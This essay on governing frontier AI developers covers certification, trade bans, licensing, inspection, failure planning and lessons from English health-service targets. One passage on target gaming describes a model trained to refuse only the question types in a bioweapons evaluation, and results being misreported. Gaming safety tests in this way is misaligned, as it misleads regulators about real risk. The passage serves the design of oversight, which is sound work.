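The certification plan depends on the trade ban, and a ban works only if other countries are willing to enforce it. When the United States and its partners restricted Thai airlines, their own travellers could use other airlines. AI has far fewer suppliers, and most of the leading ones are American or Chinese. If the United States and China both stayed out of the plan, its members would be banning most of the world's best AI.

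Suppose joining would cost American developers $20 billion a year in delays and paperwork, and they earn $60 billion a year from customers in member countries. Being shut out of those countries would then be worse for them than joining. But if those customers would lose $200 billion of output without American models, the US government can expect the members to drop the ban before it has to join. The ban works only if it hurts the excluded country more than joining would and costs the members less than they think the added safety is worth.

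Members could make their threat to ban AI models from uncertified countries more believable by narrowing it. They might keep using models already on the market and refuse only new ones. At first they would lose only the latest improvements, but the loss would soon grow because AI is advancing quickly. Or they might apply the ban only to government purchases. Neither version would stop people from downloading open-weight models, and hardly anyone could trace every product that a banned model had helped to design.

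Some members also control supplies that the leading states need. The Netherlands, which signed both the September call and the Paris Call, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American technology, and the United States has already used this to influence where ASML can sell them. A Dutch government is therefore unlikely to start a dispute with the United States over an AI certificate.

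If the United States joined, the plan would become much stronger against everyone else. Few countries that hope to attract developers could do without American customers and chips, so certification would prevent developers from moving to countries without rules. But it would do less to discipline the United States itself. The FATF gave the United States its lowest rating in 2016 for rules on identifying who owns companies, but never put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

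Port inspections suggest an alternative for countries that can't make the leading states join. Inspectors don't have to trust the country where a ship is registered, because they can examine the ship themselves. Similarly, the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan could test models sold in their markets and share the results, whatever rules the developer's home government has. In a video message to the Barbados summit, Macron argued for a related use of market access, which he said should be conditional on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles.

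Testing the model may also be easier to defend under trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that WTO rules allow restrictions that are necessary for safety or security. Part of the test for necessity is whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. If a country can examine a model directly, it will be harder to justify a ban based on the model's origin.

Governments could do this without waiting for a treaty. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, made a similar point about the September call, warning in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already hold developers to account under existing laws. He is right about the timing, but his remedy still depends on the same two governments.

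Tests at the border don't reach a model that its developer is still training or uses only internally. Covering those models would require an agreement between the United States and China. Certification suits such an agreement better than IAEA-style inspection, because each country could show that its own regulator carries out agreed checks without letting foreign inspectors into its developers' offices. Each would still worry about secret projects that the other's regulator ignored or helped to hide. Counting the chips in large data centres would reduce that worry, but would require letting some inspectors in.

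## Where the comparison with public services fails for private firms

An international auditor can check whether a country has a competent AI regulator, but the regulator still has to get private companies to follow the rules. Several frameworks for AI governance make this step look easier than it is because they put the company at the bottom of a hierarchy, roughly where a school or hospital would be in a public service.

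### Companies as the bottom level

*A Practical Multilevel Governance Framework for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Pöhler, Diepold and Wallach, 2024) describes six nested levels: international bodies, national governments, the industry or domain, the company, the project team and the individual engineer. A higher level can "exercise power onto a lower level" by writing or enforcing rules, and people at a lower level can take part in decisions made above them. An engineer worried about a product could raise the concern in the team's regular review or with an ombudsperson, and the company could propose a standard to a national body.

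In *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance*, Choung, David and Seberger (2023) describe three levels, governments, corporations and citizens, connected by trust. They expect responsibility to "fall heavily on the corporations", which would respond to laws and public demand. Companies could set up internal review boards like those that approve university research, and auditors would check their ethics. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) arranges rules instead of organisations, with laws at the top and more detailed standards and certification below.

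These frameworks help identify who could act on a problem. The six-level version also covers whether an engineer who sees a danger has anyone to tell, which legal analysis tends to miss. But drawing the company below the government suggests that the government can direct it as it directs its own bodies. Pöhler and colleagues rely heavily on codes of conduct and voluntary standards, and they concede that nobody can enforce these directly. They suggest that insurers, research funders and publishers could apply pressure instead. A frontier developer that funds its own research and publishes it on its own website has little reason to fear pressure from funders or publishers.

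The hierarchy fits better when all the organisations in it are public. CDDO's *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model*, named after the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office, combines central guidance and shared evaluation standards with delivery by the body that runs the service. If a job centre ignores the guidance, its department can order it to comply.

### The argument by analogy

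The reasoning behind such hierarchies goes roughly like this:

1. Public services work well when the centre sets standards, an inspectorate checks and local bodies deliver.
2. AI oversight involves the same jobs. Somebody writes standards, somebody checks, and somebody builds and runs the systems.
3. AI oversight should therefore follow the same division, with developers in the place of schools and hospitals.

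The jobs are similar, and a checker who doesn't answer to the provider is as valuable for an AI model as for a school. But the provider in the third step is not local. A head teacher knows the pupils and the neighbourhood, while a developer in San Francisco supplies the same model to Leeds and Lagos and has no special knowledge of either.

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) separates a vertical dimension of governance (state, regional, global) from a horizontal one (statutory regulation, co-regulation, self-regulation). Letting developers write their own rules is a step towards self-regulation rather than a transfer of rule-making to a lower level of government.

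A private developer has a weaker claim to deference than a local government does. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the philosopher Andreas Follesdal's distinction between two reasons for subsidiarity: a lower level may do the job effectively, and self-government is valuable in its own right. The second reason lets a town claim the right to run its own schools even if the ministry would run them slightly better. A company can't make that claim about risks to outsiders, because the people at risk don't elect its board.

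The analogy also takes for granted six conditions that hold, more or less, for an English state school:

1. The centre can give the provider orders.
2. The centre pays for the provider.
3. The provider is tied to a territory.
4. Inspectors have a right of access and know enough to judge what they see.
5. The service changes little between inspections.
6. Somebody can take over a provider that fails.

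### Orders and licences

The political scientist Christopher Hood and four colleagues studied the bodies that oversee British government for two years and published the results in 1999 as *Regulation inside government*. *Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age* (Hood and Scott, 2000), a later paper by two of them, distinguishes managers from regulators. A manager can issue "orders of the day" and move staff and money at will, whereas a regulator works at arm's length and so has to issue general rules, watch what happens and try to correct departures from them.

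By this definition, governments already regulate many of their own services instead of managing them. *Regulation Inside Government* (Hood, James and colleagues, 1998), an article from the same project, argued that regulation inside UK government was comparable in scale to the regulation of business and had grown sharply over two decades, even as public organisations shrank. Central government therefore has less direct command over public services than the analogy suggests, so a private developer is less of an exception.

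Regulators of firms have one advantage over regulators of government. Hood and Scott cite a 1977 article by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, who argued that government regulates itself less effectively than it regulates business because regulators of government usually can't prosecute. Hood and Scott think this still needs proper testing, since some regulators of government can prosecute and some regulators of business can't. But the argument is plausible, because a fine on a developer takes money from shareholders, while a fine on a public hospital takes it from patients.

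The power to direct daily work is harder to replace. A health ministry can send a new manager and extra nurses to a struggling emergency department, but no AI regulator can make a company's best researchers spend a month on a safety problem.

Licensing is the best substitute, because it lets a regulator attach conditions to one company and change them later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes domestic regimes that could require approval before a frontier training run, independent evaluations during it, and audits of data centres. A government might also stop a company that broke the rules from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips. That would deter a rich developer much more than a million-dollar fine, because the developer can't train a frontier model without the chips. However, a licence mostly works by prohibition, so the regulator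 can stop a training run but can't make the company do the next one well.

A milder option is "enforced self-regulation", which Hood and Scott take from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. Companies write their own rules, and the regulator steps in only when a company fails, with increasingly tough sanctions. California's SB 53 adopts only part of this model, because developers write their own safety frameworks but the main sanction is a fine. A fuller version would let the state order a better framework after the first failure, require outside approval for releases after the second, and suspend releases after the third.

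*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours giving insurers a role, on the grounds that insurance is a mature industry that governments know how to regulate. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its clients and charge careless ones more. This should work for losses that insurers can price. But since 1957, American law has limited nuclear operators' liability because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and losses from an engineered virus would be even harder to price.

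### What a licence cannot specify

A licence can require only what its drafters can describe. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) sets out the standard economic model of this problem. It compares public employees with private contractors, and notes that any regulation can also be read as a contract with gaps.

In their model, the person who runs a facility can work on cutting costs or improving quality. The contract covers neither, and cutting costs also lowers quality. A private owner can cut costs without the government's permission, but has to bargain with the government to get paid for an improvement. A public manager needs permission for both. The government can also replace the manager and keep much of the benefit of the manager's ideas, so the manager has weaker incentives.

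Suppose the facility is a programme that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. With effort worth $2 million, the manager could find a way to run it that saves $10 million but makes the public worse off by $9 million. With effort worth $4 million, the manager could develop a better test, worth $10 million to the public after running costs. A private owner keeps all of the saving and half the value of the better test, while a public manager gets 30 percent of the net benefit of either.

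| In $ million | Gain to society | Gain to a private owner | Gain to a public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper programme | 10 − 9 − 2 = −1 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0.3 × (10 − 9) − 2 = −1.7 |
| Better test | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 | 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1 |

Society gains $5 million under the private owner, who does both, and nothing under the public manager, who does neither, so private ownership is better here despite the harmful cut. But if the better test were worth only $6 million, the private owner would lose $1 million on it (3 − 4 = −1) and wouldn't do it. The owner would then make only the cut, society would lose $1 million, and public ownership would be better.

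Hart and colleagues conclude that private firms should generally make weapons, because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation matters a great deal. They think maximum-security prisons should stay public, because nobody can write down in advance exactly when a guard may use force. A frontier developer resembles both cases. Innovation is vital, including in safety, but many dangerous shortcuts are hard to describe. Their model therefore gives no clear argument for nationalising developers, but it does suggest that detailed rules would help most where a company can save a lot of money at other people's expense.

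Hart and colleagues make two assumptions that fit AI badly. They assume that a cost cut saves at least as much as the lost quality is worth, before counting the effort of finding the cut, and that the two sides bargain and split any gain equally. But a developer might save $10 million by weakening its security and create an expected harm of $100 million. In the model, the government would then pay the developer $55 million to leave its security alone, which covers the $10 million in lost savings and half of the $90 million gain from cancelling the cut. Developers would therefore profit from looking for dangerous shortcuts. A real government would ban the shortcut instead, but it can only ban shortcuts it knows about.

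The main model also leaves out competition, which Hart and colleagues discuss separately. If customers can judge quality and switch suppliers, a private firm that cuts corners loses business. This protects the qualities of an AI model that customers notice, such as how well it writes software. But customers can't easily see whether a developer has halved its security team, and the victims of a virus may never have been customers. Competition could therefore improve the visible qualities while adding to the pressure to save money on the rest.

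Private prisons in the United States illustrate the problem of incomplete rules. The American Correctional Association has 463 standards for adult prisons, but most require a prison to have a written policy without specifying what it must say. SB 53's requirement for a safety framework leaves similar gaps. In Tennessee, a state evaluation rated one private and two public prisons as very good overall. Yet over fifteen months the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the public ones reported 21 and 51. This is weak evidence, because the sample is only three prisons and they may have counted injuries differently.

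### Money and procurement

The government pays for almost everything an English state school does, while investors and customers pay for frontier AI. Prabhakar and colleagues put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. A ministry can't use its budget to steer companies funded on that scale.

A government can still attach conditions to what it buys. If a developer makes $400 million a year in profit from selling a government $1 billion of services, it will accept conditions that cost it up to $400 million a year. Keeping logs, giving notice of updates and cooperating with auditors would cost far less than that. But if the government demanded a two-month delay to every new model worldwide, the developer would probably give up the contract. Procurement therefore works well for controlling what the government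 uses, but poorly for controlling what a developer releases to everyone else.

Buying can also make the government dependent on its supplier. Hart and colleagues give the extreme example of privatised foreign policy, where the government would have to pay the contractor to change course whenever it changed its mind about a country. A ministry that has built its computer systems around one company's model faces a milder version of this problem, and should keep the ability to switch suppliers.

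*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also explores a much larger public role, in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs jointly with companies at a few highly secure facilities. As a partner, a government could see and influence decisions that it would not learn about as a customer. Companies would join mainly to get advanced chips, so those that can already buy enough would have little reason to join unless the government restricted the supply.

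### Territory and market access

Unlike a school, a private firm can leave the jurisdiction that oversees it. Parents who dislike how the council runs a school can vote against the councillors, but most users of a frontier model have no such vote.

However, the tie to a territory has the best substitute of the six conditions. A government can require firms that sell in its market to follow its rules, as the EU does. Large data centres are also almost as hard to move as schools, because they need buildings, cooling and a huge supply of electricity. Inspectors can find them, and a court can order the owner to turn them off. A developer could still build its next data centre somewhere else.

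### Inspectors' access and knowledge

A legislature can give inspectors the same right to enter a company as they have to enter a school, and the EU and Illinois have already given AI evaluators and auditors some rights to see company information. It is harder to ensure that the inspectors understand what they find. School inspectors have often been teachers, and there are hundreds of thousands of those to recruit from, but most people who understand how frontier developers train their models work for these developers.

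Hood and Scott call the social and professional distance between a regulator and the people it oversees "relational distance". According to the theory, which comes from the sociologist Donald Black, regulators treat people more informally and sympathetically when this distance is smaller. Some regulators hire from the profession they oversee, on the principle that people who know how rules are evaded are best at enforcing them. The Chinese Imperial Censorate did the opposite and chose only members with no close relatives in the bureaucracy they oversaw.

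British government has used both approaches and also mixed them, for example by putting an outsider in charge of a staff of insiders. That mix looks suitable for AI. Former company researchers could run the tests, and someone with no past or likely future in the industry could decide how to respond to the results.

Embedded inspectors learn more than visiting ones, but only if the company can't control them. Hart and colleagues describe an immigration detention centre in New Jersey that the company ESMOR ran for the federal government in the 1990s. Government officials worked on site, but ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them and once encouraged the government to reassign an officer who had complained about the centre. A few months after that complaint, detainees rioted and the guards ran away. The officials' agency could have enforced the contract much more firmly than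 it did.

AI evaluators inside a company would therefore need the right to speak to staff in private, and an employer that acts on their warnings. The company should have no say in choosing them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

The number of inspectors matters too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) reports that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation spent about £90 million in 2022 and had 671 staff, or nearly twenty for each licensed nuclear site. The Civil Aviation Authority had 1,270 staff and the medicines regulator 1,177. The institute expected AI regulation to need resources on a similar scale. That may be too many staff for frontier developers alone, because there are so few of them, but the EU's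 team for all general-purpose models is far smaller, at about 36 people.

### Changes between inspections

Ofsted inspects a typical school about every four years. The school will have changed by then, but it still teaches roughly the same subjects in the same way. A developer that updates its model every two weeks makes 26 changes between yearly audits, and any of them could weaken a safeguard.

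More frequent inspections wouldn't solve this, because a thorough audit may take longer than two weeks. Tying inspections to changes would be better. CDDO's model for British public bodies has five triggers for reviewing an update to an AI model, and the response depends on the case. The nuclear industry has a stricter, legally binding version. Operators of British plants have to sort proposed modifications by how much they could affect safety, and the regulator can require them to get its agreement before making the most serious ones.

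A frontier developer could immediately change how its model answers cooking questions, while a large increase in the model's ability to run laboratory equipment could require a new test first. However, the company would classify its own changes, so an inspector would have to check a sample of those it called minor.

A model is easier to inspect than a school in one respect, because every customer who uses a given version gets the same parameters, while lessons differ from classroom to classroom. Inspectors can therefore learn something about the service all those customers receive from a good test of that version.

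### Taking over a failing developer

The English education secretary can transfer a failing school to another trust, and the pupils may notice little change. Governments can do something similar with private firms. When the American parent of Silicon Valley Bank UK collapsed in March 2023, the Bank of England sold the British bank to HSBC over a weekend for £1. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, a court put it into special administration, an insolvency procedure that keeps an essential service running. The government lent Bulb money until Octopus Energy took over its customers.

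These procedures mostly deal with companies that run out of money, but a dangerous AI developer might be extremely profitable. The British government's intervention at British Steel in April 2025 is a closer precedent. The company's Chinese owner was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, so Parliament passed a law in a single day that let ministers direct how the company ran them, which took control away from the owner but left it with its shares.

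An AI developer depends on staff who can leave. If the government took one over against their wishes, it could end up with the models and hardly anyone who understood them. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was reinstated within days. This was less of a risk at the Scunthorpe steelworks, because the blast furnaces could not be moved and most of the steelworkers wanted to keep them going.

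Finding a new operator is also difficult. Many trusts can run a school, but only a few companies can run a frontier model safely, and they are the failed developer's competitors. Selling the model to one of them would give more power to a company that the government already finds hard to control. Appointing a temporary administrator with a limited role would be more realistic. The administrator could keep hospitals and other essential customers connected, protect the model's parameters from theft, and stop further training while the government decided what to do.

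### Targets in English health care

The comparison with public services also depends on public bodies following the intent of central standards. The history of targets in the English health service gives reason to doubt that they do.

In 1992 the government launched the *Health of the Nation* strategy, with priorities such as reducing heart disease. *Learning From the European Experience of Using Targets to Improve Population Health* cites an independent evaluation that judged the strategy's effect on local policy-making "negligible" by 1997. Local health authorities had more pressing concerns, such as waiting times and budgets.

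From 2001 the government applied much stronger pressure by publishing an annual star rating for each health service organisation, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers with bad results risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror". Reported results improved a lot. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody waiting for a planned hospital admission in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, which didn't use star ratings.

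But some organisations had cheated or neglected whatever the targets left out:

- About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their records to show that they reached patients within the target of eight minutes.
- Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they could be sure of seeing them within four hours of entering.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count. At least 25 people lost their sight over two years.

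In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations gamed the targets. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96 percent of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but in patient surveys only 77 percent said they were.

Bevan and Hood list four possible explanations for a good score. All four could apply when a developer's model passes a test of whether it will help with biological weapons, and a regulator who sees only the score can't tell which one does. The model may be safe. The company may have concentrated on this test and neglected the risk of cyberattacks, which nobody measured. It may have trained the model to refuse only the kinds of question in the test. Or it may have misreported the result.

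A target can also discourage a company from doing better than it has to. In the Soviet Union, planners based next year's target on this year's output, so "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent", as the economist Alec Nove put it. If regulators raise safety requirements to match the best recent result, a developer has a reason not to disclose its best safety work.

Gaming will probably be worse in private firms, because a passing score could be worth billions of dollars to them. Besides keeping test questions secret and repeating some tests, regulators should look for harm in areas that no target covers. They also shouldn't expect every company to behave alike. New Zealand set a similar target for emergency departments in 2009, and *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examines why gaming varied across four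 organisations and over time.

### Banks, nuclear operators and care homes

Governments already supervise some private firms very closely, and that supervision is a better guide to overseeing AI than the supervision of schools. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that every regulatory system it examined, including those for finance, aviation and nuclear power, was based in statute, and that none treated voluntary standards as enough.

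| | Banks | Nuclear operators | Care homes in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| What replaces direct orders | A licence, and rules about who may run the bank | A licence with detailed safety conditions | Registration, which the regulator can restrict or cancel |
| Who mainly pays for supervision | The banks | The operators | The care providers |
| Contact between inspections | Regular reports, and examiners based at the largest US banks | Inspectors based at every US power plant | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and alleged abuse |
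| If the firm fails | The authorities can sell the bank or run it temporarily | The regulator can stop the plant, and the state may pay to keep it safe | The council keeps care going while another operator takes over |

Central standards, independent inspection and the right of access carry over to all three industries. But the firms pay fees to the regulator instead of receiving a budget from the centre. Local delivery carries over only to care homes, which serve people in a particular place.

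Close supervision can still fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its staff had found serious problems but hadn't pressed the bank hard enough to fix them. Embedding AI evaluators in a company would be of little use if the evaluators' managers also failed to press the company to fix the problems they found.

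Care homes have had the opposite problem, because their regulator, the Care Quality Commission, had the legal power to inspect them but didn't use it often enough. In 2024 an official review found that about one in five of the places the commission could inspect, including hospitals and clinics as well as care homes, had never received a rating.

Among these industries, nuclear power is closest to frontier AI in how much harm one failure could do, and banking is closest in how quickly a firm that looks healthy can get into trouble. Neither industry has an equivalent of a stolen model, which can keep running after a regulator has shut down its developer.

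Care homes and banks show that governments should prepare for the failure of private firms. Southern Cross, then Britain's largest care home company, collapsed in 2011 with about 31,000 residents. Parliament responded in 2014 by making the regulator monitor the finances of the largest providers, so that councils would get some warning. Since 2010, American law has required the largest banks to write "living wills", which explain how the authorities could wind them up without a wider crisis.

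A frontier developer could write a similar plan while it is healthy. The plan would name the people who could keep the safeguards running, the customers that can't lose the service suddenly, and where the company stores copies of its models. Without that information, an administrator might spend the first few days looking for the copies.
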